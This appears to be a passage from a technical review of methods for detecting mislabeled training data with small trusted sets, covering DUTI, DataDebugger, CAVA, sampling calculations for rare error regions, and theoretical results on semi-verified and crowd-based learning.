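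If the trusted items are on the left side of the flipped peak and DUTI corrects only the left half, the corrected labels would climb to about +1 at $x = 1.25$ and then drop at once to −1. A smooth model cannot fit that drop, so it would leave large errors on both sides. Correcting the right half as well removes the drop but adds to the penalty for changed labels. DUTI repeatedly halves the weight of that penalty, so at some point the reduction in error outweighs the added penalty. Each corrected label in effect becomes evidence about its neighbours, including those too far from any trusted item for direct similarity to matter.

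The trusted items are still needed to start the process. The flipped labels bend sharply at the two ends of the peak but are smooth in between, so the self-consistency term alone does little to correct them. An influence score, by contrast, does not measure whether the labels fit together after a correction.

### When smoothing overwrites correct labels

The same mechanism does damage if the correct labels contain a real jump. Suppose they fall from +1 to −1 at $x = 1.25$, as a benefit payment might stop abruptly at an income limit, and annotators inverted only the labels between 1 and 1.25. About 12 labels are wrong instead of 24, but DUTI receives the same data as before, so it would flag the same 25 points, about half of them with correct labels. Anyone who accepted its corrections would replace the jump with a smooth curve and introduce errors of up to 2 just above $x = 1.25$. The influence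 score and the nearest-neighbour rule, which did worse in the original experiment, would leave most of these labels alone.

A trusted item on the right side could distinguish the two cases. At $x = 1.4$, the correct label would be about 0.59 if the whole peak had been flipped and about −0.59 if the jump were real.

Something like this happened with real labels when Xiang, Ye and colleagues tested DataDebugger, a tool that combines a faster version of DUTI with a map of the training data. Their paper, *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data*, used 37,497 photographs of clothes in 14 classes, with labels taken from sellers' descriptions. Of these labels, 61.73% were correct. A machine-learning expert verified 100 trusted items, and the software then changed 7,961 other labels, which raised accuracy to 69.14%. But in one part of the map, it wrongly changed a cluster of labels from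 "Jacket" to "Down Coat". When the expert zoomed in, he found no trusted items there and suspected that the surrounding labels had spread into the gap. He had the software recommend 20 more trusted items for the wider region and chose another five himself in the affected part.

The expert had also rejected one recommended item before the first round, a correctly labeled piece of knitwear. The items around it on the map belonged to other classes, and he feared that its label would spread to them. A correct trusted label can therefore cause errors if the learner treats items from different classes as similar.

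Spreading the labels still helped on average. In a test by Xiang and colleagues on 10,000 handwritten digits, 10% of them mislabeled, the software used 300 trusted items to change 875 labels, raising label accuracy from 90% to 94.89%. Of the new labels, 573 were right. The other 302 either replaced a correct label or swapped one wrong label for another. An expert who checks every flag before changing a label, as DUTI is designed for, would avoid these new errors, but checking 7,961 flags would defeat much of the purpose of using a small trusted set.

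### Small shifts in a trusted item's position

The evidence from a trusted item depends on its exact position as well as its general region. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, tested this for Shapley values using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts an item's class from the five training items closest to it. They added Gaussian noise to the features of the validation items, which serve as the trusted set here, and left the labels unchanged. The results therefore apply to trusted items that are slightly out of place and do not cover those with wrong labels.

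When random noise moved the validation items, the Shapley values bunched closer to zero and fewer of them were positive, both on artificial data and on records of credit-card customers. This happened because moving a validation item changes the order of its neighbours in the training data.

The effect of noise on Shapley values depended on how close the validation item was to the boundary. Shen and colleagues classed an item as near the boundary if the labels of its five nearest training neighbours were sufficiently mixed. With a single validation item near the boundary, noise shrank the values towards zero because positive and negative contributions cancelled, but the spread of values hardly changed when the item was away from the boundary. Noise reduced the number of positive values more when the validation items were away from the boundary. With two such items, about 700 training items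 lost their positive value, compared with roughly 500 and 300 in the pairings that included a boundary item.

Both shifts can hinder a search for label errors. If all values move towards zero, the gap between the values of wrong and correct labels may narrow. If the rule flags every item whose value is not positive, the list grows even though no training label has changed. Shen and colleagues did not plant wrong labels, so the size of the loss in detection is unknown.

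They also propose a correction that rescales the contributions of boundary and non-boundary items separately to restore their original spread, then shifts all the values until the share that is positive matches the original. On the artificial data and six real datasets, this brought the values much closer to those from the clean validation set. But it uses statistics from the clean set, so it is better suited to an owner who adds noise to protect private data than to someone whose trusted items were noisy from the start.

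### Confident errors where nobody has looked

If a large group of similar items has consistently wrong labels, a model trained on them will usually be confident and wrong about the whole group. Research on confident mistakes is therefore relevant, although most of it concerns gaps in the training data rather than wrong labels.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, studied a classifier that detects hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid it. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If the classifier misses 5% of those, a person checking random pages would need to read about 20,000 to find one missed case. The usual remedy is to sample more heavily from pages the model classifies with low confidence, but this mostly finds errors close to the decision boundary.

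Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find pages that a hate-speech classifier would mislabel, with a larger bonus the more confident its mistake. Their early designs failed because participants submitted harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged, which were easier to find than missed hate speech. The final version made the two kinds of error separate tasks, and the classifier had mislabeled 27% of the pages submitted, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly over its confidence scores. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the error rate was more than 25% among submitted pages and 16% in the sample. In a quarter of the errors that participants found, the classifier had been fully confident that the page was harmless.

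The errors the players found also had something in common. A new model trained on some of them classified the others fairly well, which would be unlikely if they were unrelated. It did poorly on the errors from the ordinary sample, and a model trained on the ordinary sample did poorly on the errors the players found. The players had found whole areas that the original classifier missed and that the usual check had not covered.

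Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues automated part of this search in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016). In one test, they trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black. The classifier could separate these by colour alone, so it was liable to call a white dog a cat with high confidence. Their method takes the items that the model confidently assigned to one class and groups them by their features and the model's confidence. A person then labels one item from each group. The method divides the remaining label requests between groups where it has already found errors and groups it has barely explored. In the test, it requested few labels for white cats, which had been in the training data, and many for white and brown dogs. It did better than checking items at random, checking the least confident predictions, or checking the items furthest from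 the training data.

Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the method assumes errors are concentrated in certain parts of the data and that the available features can describe those parts. If the features cannot, they argue, no method can beat blind search. The search also used many labels, up to a fifth of all the items under examination, whereas DUTI is meant to work with far fewer trusted items than training items.

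Later work calls a group on which a model does unusually badly an error slice. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), the traditional definition is that a group $S$ is an error slice if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S] - \mathbb{E}[\ell] > \tau$$

that is, if the average loss in the group exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen threshold $\tau$. *BehaviorBox* (2025) explains that early methods compared groups defined by recorded attributes, so somebody had to have recorded the right attribute. Newer methods look for clusters in the features that a network has learned.

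Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared several of these methods on datasets with known weak groups. One dataset contains pictures of land birds and water birds, usually on matching backgrounds, and its weak groups are land birds on water and water birds on land. For each weak group, they took the cluster that matched it best and counted how many of the cluster's ten most typical items belonged to the group. The average share was about 80% for CB-SLICE in the networks it requires, compared with 62–72% for an established method called Domino and about 10% for ordinary clustering by similarity. But CB-SLICE needs a network trained to predict human-readable attributes, which for the birds included the background and 112 annotated attributes of body parts. Konforti and colleagues warn that it may do worse if such annotations are noisy or incomplete.

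Using these methods against label errors also requires measuring the loss in the definition above against correct labels. If the main annotators mislabelled an entire group and the model learned their mistake, its loss against their labels is low, and it appears to do well on that group. Finding the error requires correct labels from inside the group, which the trusted set does not contain.

### Choosing where to place the trusted items

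Random sampling of trusted items requires no advance knowledge of where errors are, but a small random sample can easily miss a small region. Every other way of choosing the items relies less on chance and more on an assumption about where errors are likely to be.

Zhang and colleagues sampled trusted items by known group in two of their tests. Half of their 40 trusted loan applicants came from the younger group that the suspected bias affected. A similar test used income records, where earlier work had suggested a bias against women. It had 1,000 training items, 218 of them with wrong labels, and the trusted items were 20 men and 20 women. DUTI again did better than the other methods. The researchers removed age or gender from the features and used the groups only to choose the trusted items. This approach requires knowing which attribute matters, having a record of it, and finding experts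 who can label items in every group. A bias against applicants from one district could still go unnoticed in a sample balanced by age and gender.

If nobody knows which attribute matters, one can group the inputs by similarity and verify some labels in each cluster. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, studied the related problem of choosing a small set of training items. Picking the items with the highest individual scores tends to select several from the same cluster, because an item's score does not fall when a near-duplicate has already been chosen. In one test, each method chose ten items from data with ten groups. The items with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 groups on average, while a method that chose each item to add coverage reached 9.7.

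Coverage of this kind depends on the features. Bai and Zhi studied how to select training data. In their theory and experiments, balancing the selection by class was enough when the classes matched the groups the learner had to distinguish. When the classes were broader than those groups, spreading the selection within each class worked better. Neither approach helped with the bird pictures, where the network's features did not separate the important subgroups. The same limit should apply to selecting trusted items. If wrongly and correctly labelled items lie in the same cluster, sampling from every cluster can still miss the wrongly labelled ones. Clustering therefore requires features that separate the errors, which is difficult to confirm without already having some examples of them.

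**Sampling by the model's uncertainty** means that the expert verifies the items on which the model is least confident. This works if errors make the model unsure, as scattered errors often do. But a consistent error makes the model confident, so this method directs the expert away from it, an objection made by both Attenberg et al. and Lakkaraju et al. Uncertain items also tend to lie near the class boundary, where Shen et al. found that noise in an item's features shrinks the Shapley values most.

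Uncertainty is more useful once somebody has noticed a pattern. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They trained classifiers to recognise comments in a particular group, such as those that mention women, using membership labels that an annotator gave for selected comments. Selecting the comments whose membership was most uncertain worked better than selecting at random. For comments that drew disagreement from other users, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available membership labels, although it needed careful tuning. A simpler classifier hardly improved on that group with fewer than 1,000 labels. People had already defined the groups before the experiment, and every comment already had a toxicity label. The experiment therefore shows how few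 membership labels it can take to map out a suspected group, but not how to find a group to suspect.

DataDebugger lets an expert choose interactively which items to verify, using a map that places similar photographs close together and colours them by their current labels. The expert looks for places where colours mix or where one class is split into separate patches, verifies some items there, spreads the corrections to other items and looks again. After four rounds and 306 trusted items, Xiang and colleagues measured a label accuracy of 75.02%, so about a quarter of the labels were still wrong. When the same expert verified the same number of items chosen automatically from the map, with more from sparse areas, accuracy reached 72.44%. In a separate test, verifying 600 automatically chosen items at once gave 74.61%. The advantage of choosing interactively was modest, and it was measured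 with only one expert, who already knew the data.

The map helped him find one systematic error. A patch of photographs labelled "Vest" lay apart from the other vests, and the software had already changed a neighbouring patch from "Vest" to "Down Coat". He checked and found that the sellers had labelled sleeveless down coats as vests. If every down coat had been labelled "Vest", the whole cluster would have been one colour, and he would have had less reason to look. He regarded single-colour clusters as usually free of label problems, and for the shawls, he accepted ten recommended items after a glance at the pictures. That glance could still have exposed a shared mistake because he was looking at the images themselves, but he saw nothing on the map that called for a closer look. Interactive choice therefore requires features that put similar items together, an expert who can recognise a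 wrong label on sight, and an error that leaves a visible irregularity in the labels.

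## How many trusted items it takes to notice an error

Random sampling can reveal an error without an expert first spotting an irregularity, but only if at least one trusted item comes from the region where the labels are wrong. The chance of that depends on the region's share of the data and the number of items the experts verify.

### The chance of missing a region

Suppose a region holds a share $q$ of the data. A random trusted item falls outside it with probability $1-q$, so the chance that $m$ independent draws all miss it is

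$$P(\text{all } m \text{ items miss}) = (1-q)^m$$

| Region's share of the data | 10 trusted items all miss | 50 all miss | 300 all miss | Items needed for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.001% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 2,995 |

Fifty trusted items will almost certainly include at least one from a region with a tenth of the data, but about 60% of the time they will miss a region with 1% of the data. The last column comes from setting $(1-q)^m$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $m$. For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, so the number of items needed is roughly $3/q$.

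The formula does not include the size of the training set. Fifty trusted items are about as likely to miss a region covering 1% of a set of a thousand as one covering 1% of a set of a hundred million, but in the larger set that region holds a million labels.

Doctors use the same calculation in reverse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if a complication occurs in none of $n$ operations, its true rate could still be up to about $3/n$, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval when $n$ is above 30. Similarly, if experts check 50 random training labels and find no errors, the error rate could still be up to about 6%. In a training set of 400,000 items, that would be 24,000 wrong labels, and all of them could lie in one region.

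*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and compared the labels with a field that employers had filled in. Judged by that field, the model missed 2,637 of the 4,787 remote jobs. A random sample of 50 postings would contain about four of these misses on average, enough to suggest a problem. But in the tenth of the data where remote work was rarest, the model missed 44 of 60 remote jobs. Those 44 are only 0.12% of all postings, so a random sample of 50 would contain none of them 94% of the time. The errors also distorted the estimated pay gap most in that tenth. Remote jobs there paid about 52% more than the others, but the estimate from the model's labels was about 15%.

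A common check is to read a random sample of only the items that a model has labelled positive. About 95% of the postings labelled remote were remote according to their text, so the model would have passed this check. But the sample, however large, would contain none of the remote jobs that the model missed, because it labelled those as not remote.

### Why one hit is often too few

If every label in a region is wrong and errors elsewhere are very rare, a single trusted item from that region can expose the problem. Usually, though, some disagreement is normal. Suppose the main annotators make random slips on 10% of items. Slips alone would then make one trusted label disagree with its training label 10% of the time, and would make both of two trusted labels disagree only 1% of the time. Two items are therefore stronger evidence, but they take more sampling to find. If the region contains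 1% of the data, a 95% chance of drawing at least two items from it requires 473 random draws, compared with 299 for at least one.

Regions where only some labels are wrong require many more. Let $p_0$ be the usual rate of disagreement and $p_1$ the rate in the suspect region. The standard approximation for the number of trusted items needed inside the region is

$$k \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

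Here $z_\alpha$ sets the risk of a false alarm and $z_\beta$ the chance of detecting a real pattern. For a 5% risk and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.645 and 0.842.

If $p_0 = 10\%$ and $p_1 = 30\%$, the numerator is $1.645 \times 0.3 + 0.842 \times 0.458 = 0.879$. Dividing by 0.2 and squaring gives 19.3, or about 20 items. This approximation is slightly too low for such small samples. An exact calculation gives 25 items, with an alarm when six or more disagree. If the region holds 1% of the data, 2,500 random draws yield 25 items from it on average, but it takes about 3,400 draws to be 95% sure of getting at least 25.

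These rates are close to those in a real dataset. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* puts the overall error rate at about 10.5%, with a range from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Each of the 16 categories has 25,000 documents. A random sample of 50 would include about three letters, one of them mislabelled, but 37% of such samples would contain no mislabelled letters. The sample would also have an even chance of missing at least one category. It could be used to roughly estimate the overall error rate, but not to show that the rate for letters is three times as high.

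The formula assumes that experts compare trusted labels directly with the original training labels, which requires drawing the trusted items from the training set. A method that uses only the trained model's predictions may have less evidence of errors. If the wrong labels are too few to change the model's predictions, as in the ten-group example, $p_1$ equals $p_0$, and no number of trusted items will reveal the errors through the predicted labels. On a noisy task, $p_0$ must also include the mistakes that a model would make even if trained on correct labels.

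### Testing many regions at once

An expert who does not know where the errors are has to test many regions, and some will look bad by chance. Suppose the expert checks 25 trusted items in each region and flags any region with six or more disagreements. A region with only the usual 10% error rate will be flagged 3.3% of the time. Across 100 such regions, the expert can expect about three false alarms, with a 97% chance of at least one.

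The simplest remedy is to divide the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the total risk at 5% across 100 regions, the test in each region may have a risk of only 0.05%. In the example above, this raises the number of trusted items needed per region from 25 to about 60, or 6,000 in total. A trusted set of 50 would provide one item for every two regions.

Testing in two stages takes less expert checking. The expert first checks 25 items in each region, then 25 new ones in any region that fails. An ordinary region fails both rounds only 0.11% of the time, and the second round adds only about 100 items if few regions are bad. But a region with a 30% error rate also has to fail twice, so the chance of detecting it falls from 81% to 65%. Farahat also recommends starting with a pilot, which should cover postings with either label, and using the results to decide where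 to read next.

The second round needs new items because people are good at finding patterns in a sample they have already seen. Someone who looks through 50 trusted items and notices that three of the disagreements involve short documents has implicitly tested length, topic, date and anything else that might have stood out. They can't count those tests, so they can't reliably correct for multiple testing.

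### Random samples and fixed quotas

When the regions are known, a quota requires far fewer trusted items than random sampling. Taking one item from each of 100 regions requires 100 items. For a 95% chance of reaching a particular region that holds 1% of the data, random sampling needs 299 items, and it needs more to reach all 100 regions.

The disadvantage appears when the errors follow a division that nobody has listed. Suppose an expert takes five trusted items from each of ten known regions, and the wrong labels form an unlisted pocket with 1% of all the data. The chance of missing the pocket depends on which region contains it:

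- If the region holds 2% of the data, the pocket fills half of it, and five items miss it 3% of the time.
- If the region holds 10%, they miss it 59% of the time, almost the same as for 50 random items.
- If the region holds 50%, they miss it 90% of the time, because the quota has moved items from this large region to the smaller ones.

A quota also distorts overall averages unless each item is weighted by the number of training items it represents. With weighting, the result can depend heavily on a few judgements. In the job postings, Farahat found that a single reading in the largest group could represent 300 records, so one careless reading there would change the estimated number of errors by 300. A mixed design, with a minimum number of items from each known region and the rest drawn at random, limits both problems.

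### Small trusted sets that work well

Despite these calculations, a few dozen trusted items were almost as good as thousands in several experiments. In one of the clearest, *CAVA* (October 2026), Mai, Lin and Nguyen looked for wrong labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

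| Trusted images | Detection AUC | Accuracy of a classifier trained afterwards |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.978 | 82.9% |
| 100 | 0.984 | 84.4% |
| 200 | 0.987 | 85.5% |
| 500 | 0.990 | 86.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.994 | 87.9% |

The chance of ranking a pair in the wrong order more than tripled, from 0.6% to 2.2%, although AUC fell only slightly. The final classifier also lost five percentage points of accuracy. Still, the 50 images did very well given that they took a fortieth of the work to verify.

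Each training label in this experiment ruled out one class for an image, for example "not a truck". Annotators can often give such a label at a glance, even when they would struggle to name the right class. The label is wrong only if it rules out the image's true class, and Mai and colleagues planted this error in 25% of the labels. CAVA compares each training image with the trusted images, which have ordinary labels, to estimate its class. If the label rules out the most likely class, CAVA flags it. CAVA can then reuse the flagged label as an ordinary one, since a photograph wrongly labelled "not a truck" shows a truck.

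This setting keeps false alarms low. Suppose the estimated class is wrong for a share $e$ of images, there are $M$ classes, and a share $\eta$ of the labels are wrong. If correct labels are spread evenly over the other classes and the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to them, the share of flagged labels that are truly wrong is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\eta(1-e)}{\eta(1-e) + (1-\eta)\,e/(M-1)}$$

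The formula divides by $M-1$ because a mistaken class estimate causes a false alarm only if it matches the one class that the label rules out. With 2,000 trusted images, $e$ was about 10.7%, so the formula predicts a precision of 96%, and the measured value was 96.6%. With ordinary labels, every mistaken estimate for a correctly labelled image would look like a label error, so the same classifier would have a precision of only about 75%, assuming the wrong labels were also spread evenly. If 1% of the "not" labels were wrong instead of 25%, the formula would predict a precision of 43%.

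CAVA also used information from outside the trusted set. The results in the table used image features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images without this collection's labels. These features already put most trucks near other trucks, so a few trusted images were enough to label each group. When Mai and colleagues trained the feature network on the 2,000 trusted images alone, the AUC fell to 0.940, and with 20 broader classes it was 0.853. The number of trusted items needed therefore depends on how well the features separate the classes.

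The trusted images were also evenly divided among the classes, so a set of 50 had five of each. In another test, Mai and colleagues removed four-fifths of the trusted images from five of the ten classes, which would leave about 1,200 of the 2,000. The AUC fell to 0.920, lower than with 50 balanced images. Most of the drop came from a rule in CAVA that matches every trusted image with an equal amount of training data. When the class proportions differ between the trusted and training sets, this rule forces some training images into the wrong class. Without it, the AUC was 0.985. Mai and colleagues list the need for a clean, representative trusted set as a limitation, and they did not test trusted images with wrong labels.

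### How good average detection can hide rare errors

The missed-region formula and the CAVA results are compatible because the experiment had no rare region to miss. About 12,500 labels were wrong, roughly 1,250 in each class, all with the same kind of error. Five trusted images per class were enough to recognise typical members of the class, and most of the wrong labels were on typical images.

AUC is also an average over all the wrong labels. If there are several types of error, and type $t$ makes up a share $w_t$ of them, then

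$$\text{AUC} = \sum_t w_t\,\text{AUC}_t$$

Suppose 98% of the wrong labels belong to a common type that the detector ranks almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. The other 2% belong to a rare type that it ranks as more trustworthy than every correct label, which gives an AUC of zero. The overall AUC would be 0.978, the same as CAVA's result with 50 images. If there were 12,500 wrong labels, 250 would be of the rare type, and an expert checking labels from least to most trustworthy would reach them last.

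Human mistakes are less uniform than planted ones, and CAVA found fewer of them. On a version of the images with 20 classes and labels from crowdworkers, the AUC with CLIP features was 0.981, but CAVA's own threshold caught only 59.6% of the errors. According to Mai and colleagues, people's errors were concentrated on ambiguous images. In another test, with planted errors, CAVA missed an untypical picture of a bridge that was wrongly labelled "not a bridge". The photograph mostly showed a stream in a forest, so CAVA matched it with trusted pictures of forest paths and kept the label. A trusted picture of a small bridge in a forest might have helped, but more pictures of typical bridges probably would not have.

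Other recent successes with small trusted sets also involve common errors. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a defence for federated learning, where many clients train a shared model on their own data. When 60% of the clients used flipped labels, the size of the trusted set made little difference to the final accuracy. With 100 trusted images, the shared model reached 89.4%, compared with at most 28.7% for a model trained on those images alone. An error that affects most clients is easy to find with 100 images. The clients also had similar data, so there was no unusual group of honest clients for the trusted images to miss. Min and colleagues also found little improvement beyond 50 to 100 trusted items for preference labels, but they were testing for two biases they had chosen in advance.

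If developers delete suspicious items without checking them, they may shrink rare regions further. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, compared six ways of scoring training items on nine datasets and found that the scores may undervalue data from underrepresented groups. Selecting data by these scores could also make the classes less balanced. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* warns that filtering might remove a minority group from a dataset entirely. Suppose a filter removes half of a region that held 1% of the data. A random trusted set drawn afterwards needs 598 items instead of 299 for a 95% chance of including one from that region. If the filter mainly removed correct labels, a larger share of the region's remaining labels is wrong.

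## When a few trusted items are enough

CAVA could work with 50 trusted images because its image features had already sorted most of the training set. Theorists have proved more general results in which the number of trusted items stays fixed while the training set grows. Most of the proofs assume something about the untrusted data, because many labellings agree with the trusted items, and those items alone don't show which labelling is correct.

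### From a short list of candidates to one answer

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies datasets in which most of the data may be worthless. In its semi-verified model, a learner receives $n$ data points, of which an unknown share $\alpha$ are genuine, meaning drawn from the distribution of interest. The rest can be anything, including points chosen by an adversary who has seen the genuine ones. The learner also receives $k$ trusted items, called verified points, which are certain to come from the distribution of interest.

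If $\alpha$ is one half or less, the untrusted data may not be enough to determine the answer. Suppose half the points cluster around 0 and the other half form an identical cluster around 10. Either half could be the genuine one. The learner can still report both 0 and 10, knowing that one of them is close to the truth. A problem is list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can produce a short list of answers that includes at least one accurate one. In this example, a single verified point near 10 would show that 10 is the accurate answer.

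The list can be short because each answer needs support from a large share of the data. Bad points that resemble the genuine ones shift the answer only slightly, while bad points that look different form clusters of their own. At most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters can each hold a share $\alpha$ of the data, so if a tenth of the data is genuine, there are at most ten. For a distribution whose standard deviation is at most $\sigma$ in every direction, Charikar and colleagues prove that a list of roughly $1/\alpha$ candidate means includes one whose distance from the true mean is at most of order

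$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

Their algorithm first gives every data point its own estimate, with a penalty that keeps the estimates close together. It then tests whether an average of many other points' estimates would fit each point almost as well as its own estimate does. A genuine point should pass, since many others resemble it. The algorithm lowers the weight of points that fail and computes the estimates again.

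Choosing from a list of $m$ candidates takes a number of verified points that grows only with $\log m$. To see why, suppose one candidate is exactly right and each of the others is wrong on at least a share $g$ of items. A particular wrong candidate agrees with all $k$ verified points with probability at most $(1-g)^k$. To keep the chance that any wrong candidate survives below $\delta$, it is enough to have

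$$k \ge \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{-\ln(1-g)}$$

With $g = 20\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this gives 24 verified points for ten candidates and 45 for a thousand. If the ten candidates might differ on only 1% of items, the number rises to 528. If the learner treats all $2^{1000}$ labellings of a thousand items as candidates, even ruling out those that are wrong on a fifth of the items takes about 3,100 random checks, more than there are items.

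The learner therefore has to use the untrusted data to shorten the list first. Charikar and colleagues ask whether such data can reduce the number of verified points a learner needs, and concede, "Clearly the answer is 'no' if we make no assumptions on the untrusted data." Their positive results assume that a share $\alpha$ of the untrusted data is genuine and that the genuine points are not too spread out.

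The results are also weaker for classification than for averages. For a linear classifier, the bound on the extra loss is of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is at least 1 before constant factors. A model that ignores its input and gives both classes a probability of one half has a loss of only 0.69, so the bound provides almost no guarantee.

### Reviewers who each judge several items

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, prove a much stronger result for yes-or-no labels by using the fact that each reviewer judges several items. There are $n$ items, and each reviewer judges a random set of $r$ of them. A share $\alpha$ of the reviewers are good, which means that each of their answers is wrong with probability at most $p$, independently of the others. The remaining reviewers can answer however they like and may work together to mislead the learner. The trusted set consists of the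 true answers for $k$ random items. With enough reviewers, the learner can recover all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of the labels if

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

A set of $r$ items has $2^r$ possible patterns of answers. A random reviewer of this set is good and gets every answer right with probability at least $\alpha(1-p)^r$. The threshold is the point at which this bound exceeds $1/2^r$. Above it, the learner can safely rule out any pattern that no more than $1/2^r$ of the reviewers gave. The learner can therefore rule out at least one pattern for every set of $r$ items, because $2^r$ patterns cannot all have more than a $1/2^r$ share.

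When reviewers judge pairs, these exclusions lead to a simple algorithm. If the answers for items A and B cannot be "yes, no", then "yes" for A implies "yes" for B. Each pair gives at least one such implication in each direction, so every item has an informative answer, one that determines the answers to at least half of the other items. The algorithm first assumes that every item has its less informative answer and checks this on random trusted items. If they all match, the assumption is probably right for nearly every item. If one does not match, that item has its informative answer, which determines at least half of the others. The algorithm then repeats this on the remaining items.

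If each reviewer judges ten items and good reviewers never make mistakes, the threshold is 1/1024, so the method works even if only one reviewer in a thousand is good. However, the proof requires more than $n^r$ reviewers, because enough of them have to judge each possible set of $r$ items.

| Items per reviewer | Threshold if good reviewers never err | Threshold if they err 10% of the time | $n^r$ for 1,000 items |
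|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 25% | 30.9% | $10^6$ |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17.1% | $10^9$ |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.3% | $10^{15}$ |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.28% | $10^{30}$ |

Only the first row looks practical. An earlier method needs only about as many reviewers as items, but each reviewer must judge a number of items that grows as $1/(\varepsilon^4\alpha^3)$. With 10% good reviewers and a 10% error allowance, each reviewer would have to judge ten million items, ignoring constant factors. Meister and Valiant leave open whether a method could work with both few reviewers and few items per reviewer.

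The number of trusted items needed does not depend on $n$, but it can still be large. For the fast algorithm, it grows roughly as $4^r/\varepsilon$. With an error allowance of 10%, that is 160 for pairs and about ten million for sets of ten, before constant and logarithmic factors. A slower method needs roughly $(r\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, or about 260 for sets of ten with the same allowance and a 5% risk of failure. It also chooses from a list of labellings. For pairs, a list of at most about 24,000 is enough to come within 10% of every labelling that the exclusions allow, whether there are a thousand items or a billion.

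At the threshold, the reviews can become useless. Suppose reviewers judge items in pairs, and exactly a quarter of the reviewers are good and never err. If the correct answers to a pair are "yes, yes", the other reviewers can split evenly among the three remaining patterns, so each of the four patterns comes from 25% of reviewers. The other reviewers could produce the same even split whatever the correct answers were. The reviews therefore contain no information about the correct answers, and each trusted item reveals only its own label.

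Two small examples from Meister and Valiant show how much the required number of trusted items can vary above the threshold. In the first, the reviews rule out every possibility except that the items are all true or all false, so one trusted item is enough to tell which.

When the second example is applied to pairs, the reviews rule out only "false, false". At most one item can then be false, but it could be any of them. If one of 1,000 items is false, 50 randomly chosen trusted items have a 5% chance of including it, and 950 are needed for a 95% chance. Recovering every label exactly can therefore require a number of trusted items proportional to $n$, which is why the theorem allows a share $\varepsilon$ of errors.

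### Using expert answers to remove bad labellers

Trusted items can also test the labellers. Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, assume that a share $\alpha$ of labellers are perfect and that the true labels follow a rule that an efficient algorithm could learn from correctly labelled data. Their method then needs an expert to label at most $2/\alpha$ items, or only one if 40% of the labellers are perfect.

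In a simplified case with 100 labellers, 40 of them perfect, and two possible labels, one expert answer is enough to determine the correct labels. If more than 60 labellers agree on an item, at least one perfect labeller is among them, so their label is correct. If neither label gets more than 60 votes, each gets at least 40. The expert labels one such item, and the method drops everyone who got it wrong. That removes at least 40 people, none of them perfect. The 40 perfect labellers now make up at least two-thirds of those who remain, so majority votes are correct from then on.

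Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, allow good labellers to make some mistakes. The number of expert answers needed still does not grow with the dataset, but a good labeller's error rate must stay below $\alpha/16$ on every item. If 20% of labellers are good ($\alpha = 0.2$), the limit is 1.25%. As an example of a mistaken majority, they cite a survey in which over 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The theorem can handle such a question only if good labellers almost never get it wrong, so someone who believes this about Philadelphia does not count as good, even if they are careful about everything else.

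### Conditions for finding every error in linear regression

The crowd results need several labels per item and a record of who gave each one. Many training sets have neither. Zhang, Zhu and Loh analyse a setting closer to DUTI's, with one label per item and a separate trusted set. They assume that correct labels are a linear function of the inputs plus random noise, and that some training labels also contain an error $e_i$. Their method chooses coefficients $b$ and errors $e$ to minimise

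$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top b - e_i)^2 \;+\; \frac{w}{2m}\sum_j(\tilde y_j - \tilde x_j^\top b)^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i |e_i|$$

where $w$ is the weight of the trusted set and $\lambda$ the penalty for proposing errors. It flags every item with a nonzero $e_i$. The flagged items are exactly the wrong ones if $\lambda$ is suitable and three conditions hold:

- No change to the coefficients affects predictions only on the wrong items. Otherwise, different coefficients could explain the errors equally well.
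- In no direction of the input space do the wrong items outweigh the correct and trusted ones by too much.
- Every error is large compared with the noise. The required size grows with $\sqrt{\log n}$.

The first two are enough to ensure that every flag is correct, and the third ensures that the method misses nothing.

Trusted items help most visibly with the second condition. Suppose one direction has a wrong item of length 3 and a correct item of length 1. The condition fails because it requires $3 < 1$. Adding a trusted item of length $s$ in the same direction changes the requirement to $3 < 1 + s^2$, which a length of 1.5 satisfies.

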